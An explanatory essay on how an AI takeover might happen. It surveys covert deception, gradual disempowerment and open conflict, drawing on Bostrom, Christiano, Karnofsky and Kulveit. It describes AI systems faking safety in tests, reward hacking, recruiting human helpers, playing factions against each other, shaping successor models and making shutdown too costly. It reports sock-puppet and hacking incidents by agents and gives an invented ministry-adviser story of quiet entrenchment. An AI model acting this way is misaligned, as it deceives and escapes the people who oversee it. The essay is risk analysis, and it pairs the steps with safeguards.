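# Covert Manipulation or Open Conflict: Which Failures of Advanced AI Are Most Plausible?

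## What is the difference between a covert and an open AI takeover?

In an AI takeover, AI systems pursuing their own goals hold the deciding power and people can no longer take it back. No takeover has occurred, and the researchers who fear one disagree about how it would happen. In a covert takeover, AI systems hide their aims and gain power through deception, persuasion or positions of trust. In an open takeover, they visibly use force or large-scale sabotage against people who are resisting. A third possibility is gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence as AI replaces them in the economy, culture and the state, without any AI needing to plan it.

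Writers define "takeover" differently. Sam Clarke and Samuel Martin, who compared the main takeover scenarios in 2021, count any outcome in which AI systems with goals undesirable by human standards make the most consequential decisions about the future. Their definition doesn't specify how this happens, so it includes a slow drift toward that outcome. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by researchers at the organisation Forethought, uses a narrower definition, in which an AI is misaligned with humanity and able to overpower it. The paper lists separately the danger that a few people take over using a very powerful AI they control.

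These writers worry about takeover mainly because it could be an existential catastrophe. In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom called an outcome "existential" if it wipes out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically curtails its potential. By the second criterion, humanity may suffer an existential catastrophe even if it survives in comfort, because it has no further say over its future.

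Misalignment is a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its developers or users intend. It can arise in two ways. In outer misalignment, the score developers use to train the system leaves out part of what they care about. For example, police software might be scored on reducing reported crime rather than actual crime. In inner misalignment, the system picks up some other aim that happened to go along with high scores during training. Clarke and Martin compare this to human evolution, in which natural selection favoured reproduction but produced creatures who care about many other things.

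The systems in question are AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks by themselves using tools such as a browser or a computer. Partnership on AI points out in *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* that an agent's failures take effect directly because the agent acts directly. Systems can be agents to different degrees. A speaker at an OpenAI forum event said the degree depends on how well a system adapts as it pursues complex goals in complex environments with little direct supervision, and compared an ordinary car with one that partly drives itself.

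The usual explanation for why a misaligned agent would seek power is that power helps with almost any goal. A system can do more with extra computers, money and influence, and it can do nothing once someone switches it off, so gathering resources and avoiding shutdown are useful steps even toward aims that have nothing to do with ruling anyone. Bostrom's example in 2002 was a machine that is given a mathematical problem and turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked. He later added that people mostly want only so much, and few would stake everything they own on an even chance of doubling it, whereas an AI might have no such limit. The argument describes a tendency, and Clarke and Martin concede that some objectives, and some ways of training, would give a system no reason to seek influence.

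### Six distinctions and three cases

The contrast between a covert and an overt AI takeover combines at least six separate questions: whether people can see what is happening, whether any AI intends it, whether it takes years or days, whether it is violent, whether people hand over power or machines seize it, and whether one system or many end up holding power.

Scenario writers have combined these in almost every way. A system could stay hidden until it kills, using a weapon it had spread in secret. Power could change hands suddenly and without bloodshed, if a general gave an order and no automated unit carried it out. Martin has sketched an "automated war" between AI forces that faithfully represent their governments but misjudge one another, which would be violence on a vast scale without any attempt to seize power. A loss of control could also be public and still meet no effective resistance,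 because any country that slows down falls behind.

AI takeover scenarios differ mainly in whether an AI intends to take control and whether people can see it happening. When no AI aims at control, the scenario is gradual disempowerment. For example, a country's firms, ministries and broadcasters might each replace staff with cheaper and better software. The state has looked after its citizens partly because it needed their labour, taxes and military service, and that reason weakens as the need declines. Jan Kulveit and colleagues wrote the best-known account of this process, and Atoosa Kasirzadeh wrote a related one of "accumulative" risk.

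An AI that aims at control can seek it secretly or by open force. *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* (Cotra, 2022) describes a model called Alex that understands how its developers train and judge it, and so could deceive them. While they remain in charge, its best way to earn reward is to look safe at all times and to manipulate them secretly when that earns more reward, since people make systematic errors of judgement and so sometimes reward deceit. If such a system were trusted to draft the security rules for other AI systems, it could widen its own access for years without a visibly hostile act. An open conflict might start when engineers discover that the software running a country's ports and power stations has aims of its own. They try to switch it off, and it cuts the electricity and sends drones against the crews.

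| | Covert takeover | Gradual disempowerment | Open conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does an AI aim at control? | Yes | Not necessarily | Yes |
| What people can see | Little, because the systems hide their aims | The changes, though perhaps not where they lead | The struggle itself |
| Speed | Slow or fast | Slow | Often sudden |
| Violence | Unnecessary | Unnecessary, though the harm may be great | Central |
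| How power moves | Systems obtain it by deceit, often from willing hands | People and institutions give it away | Systems seize it |
| One system or many | Either | Many | Either |

### From whimpers to covert preparation

The idea that humanity might lose its future slowly predates the current debate about AI. In 2002 Bostrom divided existential risks into four classes. A bang is a fairly sudden extinction. In a crunch, human life goes on but never reaches a "posthuman" stage, his term for a civilisation that technology has radically transformed. In a shriek, civilisation reaches that stage, but in a narrow and mostly undesirable form. In a whimper, a posthuman civilisation evolves gradually but irrevocably until the things people value have disappeared or nearly disappeared.

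Writers on AI have since borrowed "whimper" for slow losses of control, but Bostrom put AI in other classes. A badly programmed superintelligence, meaning an intellect far above the human level, is fourth among the bangs in his rough order of probability, behind the misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war and the shutdown of a computer simulation in which we might be living. It appears again among the shrieks. His two main whimpers were conquest by extraterrestrials and the erosion of human values by evolutionary competition, so the class was about pace, not concealment. He also remarked that a whimper might take very long to play out while the choices that make it unstoppable come early, and that idea did carry over to AI.

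He also warned of a "good-story bias". People have seen many films in which heroes defeat monsters or robot warriors and hardly any in which humanity simply ends, so they may overestimate how likely the familiar plot is. This warning applies most to open conflict with machines.

Secrecy is central to the takeover described in the sixth chapter of Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* (summarised in Katja Grace's reading guide *Superintelligence 8*). The takeover has four phases. Researchers first build a "seed" AI that can improve itself with their help. In the second phase, it becomes better than them at AI design, and its abilities increase rapidly. In the third, covert preparation, it develops a long-term plan, hides how capable it has become and pretends to be docile. If its makers have confined it to an isolated computer, it persuades a gatekeeper to connect it or hacks its way out.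 It can then earn money, acquire computing power and recruit people to act on its behalf. The last phase, overt implementation, begins when it is strong enough not to need secrecy.

In Bostrom's account, covert and overt are stages of one takeover, and the covert stage prepares for the overt one. The overt stage need not look much like a war. Bostrom imagines a strike with a weapon that the AI developed and distributed during the covert stage, which would leave people little chance to resist. He also imagines an AI so sure of its position that it doesn't attack people at all, but covers the planet with its own construction projects, and humans die from loss of habitat. He only briefly mentions takeover through hijacked politics, manipulated markets and slanted information, which he suspects would be needlessly slow for an AI that could build its own infrastructure at molecular scale.

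The sequence depends on a single system that is more skilled in areas such as strategy, hacking or social manipulation than the rest of civilisation combined. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, whom Grace quotes, objected to the step from intelligence to power. He noted that brains grew far more before humans appeared than they did with the arrival of humans, yet the earlier growth brought no comparable dominance. A superintelligence might therefore dominate people no more than an elephant dominates mice. If Davis is right, a very clever machine would still have to gain power by ordinary means, and covert preparation would be the long and difficult part of a takeover.

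### Christiano's two failures

*What failure looks like*, by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2019), did more than any other essay to weaken the assumption that a takeover would involve a single AI. Christiano thought that disaster would probably not come from a powerful, malicious AI surprising its creators, at least if progress left time to deploy AI widely first. He described a two-part alternative.

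Part I, which Christiano called going out with a whimper, starts from the fact that machine learning is good at achieving goals that can be measured over short periods. Trial and error can reveal how to get a person to vote for a candidate, but not how to help that person decide whether the candidate deserves the vote. As AI makes measurable goals easier to reach, the measures stop tracking what they were meant to represent. Companies deliver profit, in the end mostly by manipulating customers and capturing regulators. Police forces make people feel secure by hiding failures and suppressing complaints. Investors own more and more on paper, while their advisers create the false impression that their money is having an effect. For a time people notice these problems and fix the measures. Eventually the fixes become too complex for human reasoning, and people hand that work to machines, which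 also optimize for something measurable. There may be no moment at which everyone agrees that things have gone wrong, and people really will be getting richer for a while.

In Part II, some systems seek influence for themselves. Training tests a huge number of possible behaviours and keeps those that score well. A system that sought influence would score well, because performing well is how a system in training gains influence. A wide range of goals would produce this behaviour, whereas the intended goal is a narrow target. However, Christiano notes that training modifies successful systems gradually, so a system might come to do roughly the right thing before it was sophisticated enough to benefit from seeking influence. He wrote that he did not know how often influence-seekers would appear. Once present, they would be hard to remove, because giving more responsibility to systems that seem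 nice makes seeming nice the best strategy for getting responsibility.

Early on, influence-seeking systems make themselves useful and look harmless. Occasionally one fails badly, as when an automated company takes the money and disappears, or a law-enforcement system starts seizing resources and defends itself when officials try to shut it down. If society handles these small failures well, it may never see a medium-sized one that would have served as a warning. Then, during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack, automated systems begin to fail together, and people can no longer recover. The influence-seeking systems now have more to gain from controlling the aftermath than from behaving well. The result is the "bang", a failure that causes a great deal of obvious destruction.

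Part I describes a version of gradual disempowerment in which manipulation is routine, rather than a covert takeover. Its systems deceive because deception raises their score, not because they are plotting to take control, and humans lose control as a by-product. According to a discussion of the essay on the forum LessWrong, these systems are agents with broad abilities rather than simple tools. Part II moves from the covert case towards the open one, starting with hidden influence-seeking and ending in sudden breakdown. In a review beneath the essay, a reader likens this to the classic treacherous turn (the moment when an AI that cooperated while weak stops cooperating because it can now win), except that it happens piecemeal, across many systems in society.

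Even the breakdown would be hard for people living through it to classify. Christiano expected that it might look like an ordinary collapse of a complicated, brittle system, or like a conflict among humans, since many people would sympathise with the AI systems. He also allowed for "bloodless revolutions", in which leaders find that the armies and bureaucracies they nominally command no longer respond, and their attempts to fix this run into the same problem.

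### Power given and power seized

In 2021, Clarke and Martin compared seven AI takeover scenarios. They sorted them by whether AI capabilities jump suddenly, whether one system or many take over, and what kind of misalignment is involved. They did not sort them by whether the takeover is secret or violent.

| Scenario | Pace of AI progress | Systems | Misalignment | How people lose control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
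| Brain in a box | Sudden jump | One | Outer or inner | A new superintelligence seizes power |
| Flash economy | Sudden jump | Many | Outer | A well-defended machine economy uses up what humans need |
| What failure looks like, part I | Incremental | Many | Outer | Influence drains away with no clear turning point |
| Another (outer) alignment failure story | Incremental | Many | Outer | Systems take over the sensors and records by which people judge them |
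| Production web | Incremental | Many | Outer, more severe | Automated firms consume vital resources |
| What failure looks like, part II | Incremental | Many | Inner | Systems defect in a crisis |
| Soft takeoff to decisive strategic advantage | Fast but without a jump | One | Outer or inner | One project's AI pulls ahead and defeats all opposition |

How much violence Clarke and Martin expect depends on how badly training misses what people want. They compare the training score, which is made up of human feedback and figures such as output or approval ratings, to a window through which the system views the world. The system works to make the view through that window look good. In Part I of Christiano's essay, the window is large and detailed, so the view looks good only if the world stays fairly pleasant. There is no overt takeover, and Clarke and Martin see perhaps a 50% chance that the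 machines leave some humans alone, disempowered but alive.

When people can observe less of the world, faking what they see becomes easier than improving the world. In Christiano's "alignment failure story", a factory colludes with its auditors to report revenue that does not exist. People fix that fraud and others like it, which gives them false confidence. In the end the systems take physical control of their sensors and kill or disempower anyone who might interfere. Martin thought this would require hacking and possibly drones, since persuasion and other quiet means would not be enough. He expected inner misalignment, as in Christiano's Part II, to bring even more violence, because those systems' goals do not depend on appearances at all. But he added that a fight over sensors might be hard to distinguish from an attack on human opposition in general. In the production web and flash economy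 scenarios, humans could go extinct without any war, as industry exhausts farmland, drinking water and even oxygen, so the death toll is a poor guide to whether a takeover was an open conflict.

All of this is reasoning about stories, and the two writers warned that they might have misread other people's scenarios. Martin's follow-up, written with Clarke's help later in 2021, is more useful for judging plausibility because it examines what each story has to assume. A sudden scenario requires a system that can seize power starting from almost nothing. A slow scenario can involve a much less capable system, but people must keep deploying systems for years despite visible problems. In the slow stories, people give AI its power, at least at first, partly because they are competing with each other and partly because repairs seem to work. The danger arises when fixes work on weak systems but fail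 on strong ones, after people have already handed over a great deal of power. If fixes always worked, there would be no disaster, and if they never worked, a run of accidents would probably frighten everyone into stopping.

Gradual automation also changes which skills an AI would need to take over, and a slow takeover need not be peaceful. Martin argued that a system starting from nothing would rely on persuasion and hacking, since it would have to gain control of infrastructure that belongs to others. A system that already runs factories and drone fleets could use those. Gradual automation would therefore reduce the skills an AI needs for open conflict, and if people had handed over everything, there would be nothing left to take.

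A single takeover could pass through all three cases. Companies and governments automate because it benefits them, some of the systems they install have hidden aims of their own, and a war or cyberattack then gives those systems an opportunity to act openly. The final week would look like a violent uprising, though most of the power would have changed hands years earlier through contracts and procurement. The most important stage for prevention is the last one at which people can still reverse course. In Bostrom's account and in Part II of Christiano's, the systems act openly only after that stage has passed.

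## How could an AI gain control by deceiving and persuading people?

To take over covertly, an AI system would have to reach a position where people can no longer switch it off, without alarming anyone able to stop it. Accounts of how it might do this describe seven main steps, which need not come in order and could be carried out by different systems. At most steps, the AI would do what ambitious officials, suppliers and lobbyists already do, but with more patience and in more places at once.

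| Step | Ability it needs | Who could notice | What would stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appearing trustworthy in tests | Recognising a test and predicting how the tester will judge | Evaluators, and researchers who study a model's internal workings | Tests that look exactly like real use; ways to read a model's aims directly |
| Being given access and authority | Doing useful work reliably | Security staff and auditors | Narrow permissions that expire; human approval of irreversible acts |
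| Shaping what decision-makers know | Selecting and framing facts for a particular reader | Specialists with their own data | Independent measurements; a second adviser from another supplier |
| Recruiting or paying human helpers | Persuasion, money and false identities | Banks, colleagues and the helpers themselves | Identity checks on accounts; protection for whistleblowers |
| Setting factions against each other | Knowing what each group fears | Journalists and intelligence agencies | Direct contact between rivals; evidence that all sides accept |
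| Influencing the next generation of AI | Access to training data, code or grading | Researchers at the AI developer | Separate checks on training data; records of every change |
| Making removal too costly | Doing work that nobody else can do | Anyone who rehearses a shutdown | Working backups; staff who can still do the job |

Most of these safeguards are ordinary precautions against fraud. They are cheap while a system does little and expensive once it does a lot.

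### Passing tests

Developers decide whether to release a system largely by watching how it behaves, so a system with hidden aims has to behave well during that time. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports a November 2026 lecture in which Christiano said that AI systems can already notice when someone is testing them and adjust to what they think the evaluator wants. This makes good test results weaker evidence than they seem.

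In *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe*, Holden Karnofsky, who writes the blog Cold Takes, distinguishes two ways in which a test of an AI system could mislead. The system may be hiding its bad behaviour, as the cyclist Lance Armstrong hid his doping while testers caught many of his rivals. Or it may really behave well while people have power over it and change when they lose that power, as King Lear's daughters flattered him while he was deciding their fate and showed their contempt afterwards. Better detection could expose hidden bad behaviour, but the second problem is much harder to test for, because a realistic test would have to give the system a real chance to take control.

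Training can also teach concealment by accident. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in August 2026, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt described how this could begin with reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting the scoring instead of doing the task as intended. Developers train the system against the cheating they catch, then find subtler cheating and train against that too, but any cheating they still miss keeps earning rewards. The system may therefore learn to make bad work look good for longer and under closer inspection, although it started with no plan to take power and nobody wanted it to have one.

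The podcast's host, Dwarkesh Patel, objected that punishment might simply teach a system not to cheat. Parents punish children for misbehaving, and most children don't grow up to be schemers who were biding their time. Greenblatt answered that children have social instincts from evolution, and that AI systems go through far more training in which some particular cheat is rewarded. He agreed that punishment teaches some honesty, but doubted whether this outweighs all the cheating that goes undetected. Christiano (2023), in *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, had also said that a system could learn either not to misbehave or which misbehaviour people detect, and that it was unclear which way training would go.

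Patel also asked how anyone could falsify a theory in which things look better as they get worse. Greenblatt replied that better results are still good news, just less good than they appear. He had expected bad behaviour to become rarer while the worst cases became more severe, and he thought this had roughly happened, apart from a recent rise that surprised him. This is only modest support for the theory, because a system with no hidden aims would produce the same pattern if its developers had fixed the easy problems but not the hard ones.

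### Gaining access through ordinary business

In Karnofsky's account of stumbling into catastrophe, an AI gains access because companies sell it to everyone, not through an elaborate scheme. His story begins with customer-service systems that give false information or insult people. Companies correct these faults through training, and some observers conclude that market incentives are enough to make AI safe.

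AI systems then become as useful to research teams as top scientists, and companies give them open-ended goals, such as designing a car that outsells the current ones. Worse incidents follow. Some systems fake data to show that their new algorithms work. Others steal money through security flaws, or manipulate their trainers' emotions to get good ratings and sometimes to avoid being shut off. The companies respond with more training, and the number of known incidents falls. An executive presents a chart of the decline as proof of safety. A colleague points out that the number would also fall if the systems had become better at not getting caught, but has no cheap alternative. The executive answers that a less careful competitor would go ahead anyway.

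Deployment continues until AI systems manage corporate finances, help politicians write laws and run drone fleets. By then the warning signs are obvious. A bank loses a huge sum because its AI security systems helped another AI steal it. A new party devoted to AI rights takes over a small country, and many people suspect that AI systems bribed or manipulated its members. Many people demand a halt, but by the time investigators understand one incident, developers have greatly improved the AI behind it. Eventually AI systems run companies and even countries, perhaps through people they have bribed or threatened, or perhaps by force.

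Karnofsky offers this story to help readers visualise the risk, not as an argument, and he allows that misalignment may turn out to be no problem at all. His remedies include safety standards that bind every developer, so the executive could no longer use competitors as an excuse. The later part of the story is the least convincing, because the capture of a country might finally unite people. Christiano said in 2023 that he would be surprised to see anything so blatant before a takeover. He expected smaller oddities, such as an AI disabling a server, that people would need some imagination to connect with a takeover. If developers then train systems not to do such things, the systems may learn that small acts of defiance fail and that only a very large one is worth attempting.

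### Allies, factions and confusion

An AI system would need people to sign contracts, open bank accounts and enter buildings. Some would know they were working for an AI, but many would think they had an ordinary client. An AI agent made a crude attempt at this kind of manipulation in 2026, during an evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that the agent, which ran Anthropic's model Claude, posted malicious code to a public software project and then invented a second user to put social pressure on the human maintainer. According to Greenblatt, the maintainer still rejected the code.

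In his Hinton Lectures in Toronto, part of an annual series on AI safety, Christiano described what a far more capable system could do with the same methods. The AI Safety Foundation's programme, *The Hinton Lectures™ 2026*, lists three evenings from 9 to 11 November. Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that, on the first evening, Christiano said anyone who wanted to stop the AI systems after a takeover, including the US president, would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military.

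His second lecture, on staying in control of self-improving AI, discussed how human resistance might fail. Gibbs quotes him as saying that an AI working against a company or a government could act to "recruit human allies or to play off humans with conflicting goals". If a government took dramatic action to shut AI down, the AI could create confusion. Ordinary people might not know whether AI was causing the trouble, or whether a government or a technology company was abusing AI.

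An AI could turn governments and companies against each other because each has good reason to be suspicious. Governments do abuse emergency powers, and companies do mislead regulators, so the AI could often send each side true and damaging information about the other. It wouldn't have to win the argument, because if it were already gaining power, a delay would give it time to gain more.

*more thoughts on the human agi war*, a forum post, endorses the argument that a struggle with an AI would look very different from the war most people imagine. The AI would make many slow, hidden moves, none alarming enough to unite everyone against it. It would have a respectable reason for each move and remain useful to enough people that shutting it down would do obvious harm. Anyone calling for drastic action would risk looking foolish if the threat proved false. The AI might attach itself to a political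 movement, or offer a dictator advice in exchange for protection. Opposing the AI would then mean opposing its human allies, and most people would see the struggle as one more dispute among humans. The post adds that people can still prepare before any AI is able to respond.

The argument is persuasive about how confusing the early stages would be, but it is hard to act on. An honest public quarrel about AI would look much the same as one that an AI was stirring up. A government could also use the idea to dismiss its real opponents as dupes of an AI. Investigators would need evidence that doesn't depend on whose side anyone is on, such as payment records or logs of what the AI systems did.

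### Persuasion tools without a plotter

People might lose control through persuasion even if no AI wanted it. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Persuasion Tools*, argued that this could happen before anyone builds an AI with general abilities or goals of its own. He listed six kinds of tool:

- analysers, which work out what messages succeed with which audience
- feeders, which select the news and search results people see
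- chatbots, which talk to the target directly
- coaches, which tell a human user what to say to the target
- drugs that make people more suggestible
- inputs designed to make another AI change its beliefs or switch sides

The last would probably not work on humans. But an attacker who stole a copy of an AI could test enormous numbers of messages on it until one succeeded.

Most of these tools already existed in weak form in 2020, and Kokotajlo saw several reasons why they might improve faster than people's defences. Language models make it easy to measure something as subtle as a person's ideology, so developers can train a system to change it. The system can also learn from millions of conversations, while earlier propagandists had only slow and unreliable signs of success. Even small gains would matter, because a coach that made requests 30% more likely to succeed would be valuable to any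 campaign or sect.

Kokotajlo expected ideological groups to use AI persuasion tools on outsiders to win converts and on their own members to keep them. Groups with more money and data would have better tools, so the world might end up with fewer, stronger ideologies that people rarely leave. Such a society would be worse at noticing problems, including those with AI, and at agreeing on how to respond. He dates a takeover from when it becomes too late to reduce the risk, and bad collective judgement could bring that moment closer. This is a takeover only in a loose sense, because the goals are those of the people using the tools.

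Kokotajlo called his argument speculation. He thought the most likely result was a gradual and fairly small decline in public reasoning, and he gave only a 5% chance that persuasion tools were a more important cause than AI alignment. Experiments since then have measured how far AI can shift people's opinions, but not how it affects a whole society's judgement. His later forecasts also imply a shorter period in which such tools would be the main worry. By November 2026 he thought it more than 50% likely that AI would surpass every human expert before 2029, according to Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. If that is right, capable agents will soon be able to use whatever persuasion tools people have built.

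### Influencing successors and preventing removal

Developers replace their models often, so a model's plan would usually end with that model unless the next generation continued it. AI systems increasingly help write the code, tasks and grading used in training, which gives them an opportunity to influence their successors.

Greenblatt described two ways this could go wrong. In one, no AI is plotting at first. The systems are excellent at research whose results are easy to check but careless about the subtler work of making a model safe, so each generation builds a somewhat less trustworthy successor. In the other, AI systems share a memory store that people can't read. Some write there that they should wait and take over much later, and the rest adopt the plan. He also worried that systems might honestly warn of danger, and that their developer would treat the warnings as a fault and train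 them away. But he could equally imagine well-aligned systems building better-aligned successors.

The AI company may therefore be the most valuable target. *Timelines are getting crazy short* (Häggström, 2026) summarises Christiano's scenario, in which a group of agents gains effective control of the company that made them and copies itself outside it. Billions of copies then take control of internet-based infrastructure and overthrow the US government. The final takeover is open, but it depends on people not noticing the early stages. In the interview Häggström was summarising (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*), Christiano said that risk assessment and governance were probably not mature enough to detect when things started to go wrong.

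Removing AI systems can become disruptive without anyone trying to make it so. In the world that Christiano described in 2023, AI systems write most code, run data centres and factories, and do most of the monitoring of other AI systems. He didn't consider this bad in itself, and expected it in his optimistic futures too. But removing the systems would shut down much of the economy, along with the tools people needed to check that the removal had worked.

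### An illustration: the ministry's adviser

This invented example illustrates how the steps could fit together. A finance ministry buys an AI adviser to draft briefings and answer parliamentary questions. Nobody knows that the adviser aims to have as many copies of itself running as possible. In the first year this aim does not affect its work. Officials check its figures against their own spreadsheets, and the figures are right.

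In the second year the ministry connects the adviser to the tax authority and to the office that sells government bonds. The adviser rebuilds the ministry's economic forecasting model, and the new version beats the old one. Four of the six economists who maintained the old model leave. The ministry doesn't replace them because it needs to save money.

By the third year the adviser writes the page of options that the minister reads before each decision. Every fact on it is true. When the minister considers tax relief for data centres, the adviser puts the jobs they would bring to his own constituency at the top of the page and the strain on the electricity grid in an annex. One of the remaining economists notices that the forecasts about data centres always err in the same direction, and writes a memo. Her director asks the adviser to assess it. The adviser politely points out two real mistakes,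 and the director files the memo. The national auditors, who use a model from the same supplier, find nothing wrong.

When the contract comes up for renewal, the adviser drafts technical requirements that only its own successor meets. The supplier trains that successor partly on the old briefings because officials rated them highly.

An election then brings in a minister who has promised to remove the system. Her staff discover that pension payments run on code that nobody in the building has read, and that the bond office must refinance a large debt within nine days. News of the plan leaks, and the government's borrowing costs jump. Pensioners protest, and the opposition accuses her of wrecking the payment system to hide a deficit. The adviser sensibly recommends waiting until after the refinancing, but another is due in the spring. She has the legal right to refuse the adviser's recommendations,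 but the financial and political damage would be too great.

In this story, the adviser gains control of the ministry without bribes or outright lies. The ministry could have prevented this by keeping the old forecasting team, or by working without the adviser for one week a year. A takeover would also require the adviser, or other systems that shared its aim, to hold similar positions in the army, the power companies and other countries. The ministry might also become dependent on an adviser with no hidden aim, so dependence alone would not show that the adviser was plotting.

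### Could a plot stay hidden?

A covert takeover would require keeping many people fooled for years, and human conspiracies of that size tend to leak. But most of the people involved would be customers or colleagues with no secret to reveal, like the officials in the ministry. The AI might also need to actively persuade only a few people. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, a forum post, argues that the leaders of AI companies would be the first and most obvious targets. They tend to expect AI to turn out well and, like anyone, are biased in favour of things they helped create. Persuading one leader would give the AI access to computers and training runs, but that leader answers to a board, employees and a government, and the AI would have to explain to them why the leader's decisions had changed.

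Rival AI systems are a more serious obstacle. Christiano agrees that a single misbehaving system would generally not be a problem in a world full of AI, because other systems would oppose it or alert people. He worries that many systems would change sides together. While people are in control, each system does best by behaving well, since the others would expose misbehavior. But if takeover becomes possible and each system expects the others to join in, it does best by joining too. He compares this to a coup, in which people's loyalty depends on what they expect everyone else to do. A war could trigger the change, as in his 2019 essay, and so could a few early defections that made human control look weaker.

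This reply depends on how alike the systems are. Models trained in the same way may share the same faults, and copies of one model may find it easy to cooperate, as the OpenAI agents did when they hacked the AI company Hugging Face in 2026. One of the incident's investigators discusses it in Patel's *Ajeya Cotra* (2026). Systems from different developers would have less reason to trust each other. An AI looking for partners would have to reveal itself to one that might report it, and developers could make this riskier by sending out fake invitations to conspire. A mass change of sides would also end the secrecy, so it better explains how a hidden plot might become open than how it could stay hidden.

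The last difficulty is that institutions move slowly. A ministry can take years to adopt new software, and in that time its suppliers replace their models and researchers get better at interpreting them. But institutions also respond slowly to danger. Gibbs reports Christiano's view that AI could go from moderate effects to superhuman ability in a few months, and that "our brakes" may already be inadequate. AI companies also adopt their own products faster than ministries do.

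Faster progress, though, favors one kind of covert takeover over another. If AI becomes superhuman within months, it will not have time to win trust throughout a country's institutions, so a takeover would have to start inside an AI company and would probably become open soon afterwards. If progress takes a decade or more, an AI could become as entrenched as the ministry's adviser, but auditors, rivals and whistleblowers would have just as long to discover its deception.

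## Could people lose control without any AI plotting against them?

The kind of dependence that trapped the finance ministry could spread through a whole society. Some researchers think people could lose control for good this way, even if no AI system had a hidden aim and each one did roughly what its owner asked. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) starts from the observation that markets, governments and cultures serve people fairly well partly because they can't run without human participation.

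People influence institutions deliberately when they vote, strike, boycott a company or choose what to buy. They also influence them without trying, because an economy needs healthy workers and customers with money to spend, and an army needs soldiers who will obey. Kulveit and colleagues think this unplanned influence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it. If AI can do the work and the fighting, this unplanned influence disappears. Deliberate influence weakens too, since a strike achieves little when the employer doesn't need the strikers.

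People can rely on machines without being disempowered. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), permanent disempowerment requires that people lose meaningful influence over the direction of civilisation and have no realistic way of regaining it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) summarises three mechanisms that Bales described in 2024: AI systems may exercise power over people (domination), undermine their ability to get what they want (incapacitation), or play the key role in deciding humanity's future (disenfranchisement). People could be disenfranchised while remaining comfortable.

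### The economy

Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US GDP, and workers' pay has stayed around 60% of GDP for over a century. Most economic activity therefore consists of people making things for other people. People can buy coffee because they earn a living, and because farmers, shippers and baristas earn theirs by supplying it.

Earlier machines took over particular tasks, and workers moved on to others. A calculator does the arithmetic, but a person still has to judge which sums are worth doing. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could take over that judgement as well, along with nearly all other mental work, which might leave workers with no other tasks to move to.

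Competition can lead people to lose control to AI even if no firm wants that outcome. A firm whose managers check every decision will lose business to one that lets software decide faster. Training a human expert takes years, whereas a company can copy an AI system for the price of computing power. Employers also pay payroll taxes and meet safety standards for their staff, with few equivalent costs for software. Automation also speeds up when people expect it, because they stop training for jobs they think will vanish, and employers then have fewer people to hire.

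People may get little warning from wages. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues base on work by economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, wages rise early in automation and collapse shortly before machines can do everything.

The outcome could be mild or severe. In relative disempowerment, people live well on investments or state payments, but a growing share of the economy serves purposes unrelated to them, such as building computing centres for other machines. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run firms outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and people struggle to afford necessities even though the economy is richer than ever. They might still have unlimited entertainment, because anything that takes only mental work to produce would be cheap.

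### Culture

Kulveit and colleagues treat culture as a contest between ideas, habits and beliefs that spread by copying. Some spread because they help people, as recipes and currencies do, and others because they exploit human weaknesses. But there has always been a limit to how harmful a successful belief could be, because a community that adopts a ruinous one tends to lose out to its neighbours, and the belief declines with the community.

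That limit depends on ideas needing people to survive. If AI systems write, recommend and preserve most of what circulates, an ideology that is disastrous for people could persist without them. AI could also test new messages much faster than societies learn to resist them. Learning to resist spam, for example, was slow.

In 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes became volatile and hostile and called itself Sydney. Users posted their conversations, newspapers wrote about them, and the text entered the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting could then make other companies' models behave similarly. This early example shows that machines can pass on a cultural pattern. However, the harm was small and developers now usually train their public models not to behave this way, so the case is not evidence that people are unable to stop such a pattern.

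People might welcome most of these changes. AI companions offer patience and affection that many people can't get from anyone else, and avoiding AI becomes harder once friends and colleagues communicate through it. Kulveit and colleagues compare the possible result to the position of many Indigenous cultures in North America. Modern tools have helped their artists produce elaborate work and reach wider audiences, but these peoples have little influence over the states they live in.

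### The state

Kulveit and colleagues draw on the historian Charles Tilly, who argued that states became more responsive to their citizens because they depended on them. A government that wanted skilled workers and a motivated army had reason to provide schools and extend political rights. Rentier states, which live mainly on income such as oil revenue, have less need to bargain with taxpayers and can buy the loyalty of the elite and the army.

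The comparison has limits, since Norway earns a great deal from oil and remains a democracy. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil, and it still depends on its citizens' work. Strong institutions can evidently survive large oil revenues, but nobody knows whether they could survive if the state needed hardly any human labour.

The other source of popular influence is that governments need people to use force for them. Soldiers and police can refuse orders, and a government that mistreats the population they come from risks a coup. Automated surveillance and weapons would remove much of that risk, and could let a government stop protests before they grew. Competition between countries also encourages this automation. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) applies the argument to armed forces, where commanders may come to think it irresponsible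 to keep human operators once machines are faster and cheaper. It also raises the question of whether a military AI system could allow the kind of disobedience human soldiers are capable of.

Elections could continue while people lost control. Politicians would still make decisions in name, but AI systems would advise them on which laws to pass, draft the laws and interpret them. Crime might fall and public services might improve, but citizens might need an AI system just to understand the rules that apply to them.

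### An example: tax revenue after automation

A simple calculation shows how a government's incentives could change. Suppose a country has a national income of 1,000 billion, and 60% of it goes to workers, which is labour's share of US GDP. The other figures are illustrative. The country taxes all income at 30%, so wages supply 60% of its revenue. (The share would be higher if it taxed wages more heavily than profits.) Over the following years, AI-run firms replace most workers and the economy doubles in size.

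| Billions per year | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| National income | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Wages | 600 | 200 |
| Profits and other capital income | 400 | 1,800 |
| Total tax revenue | 300 | 600 |
| Tax from wages | 180 (60%) | 60 (10%) |
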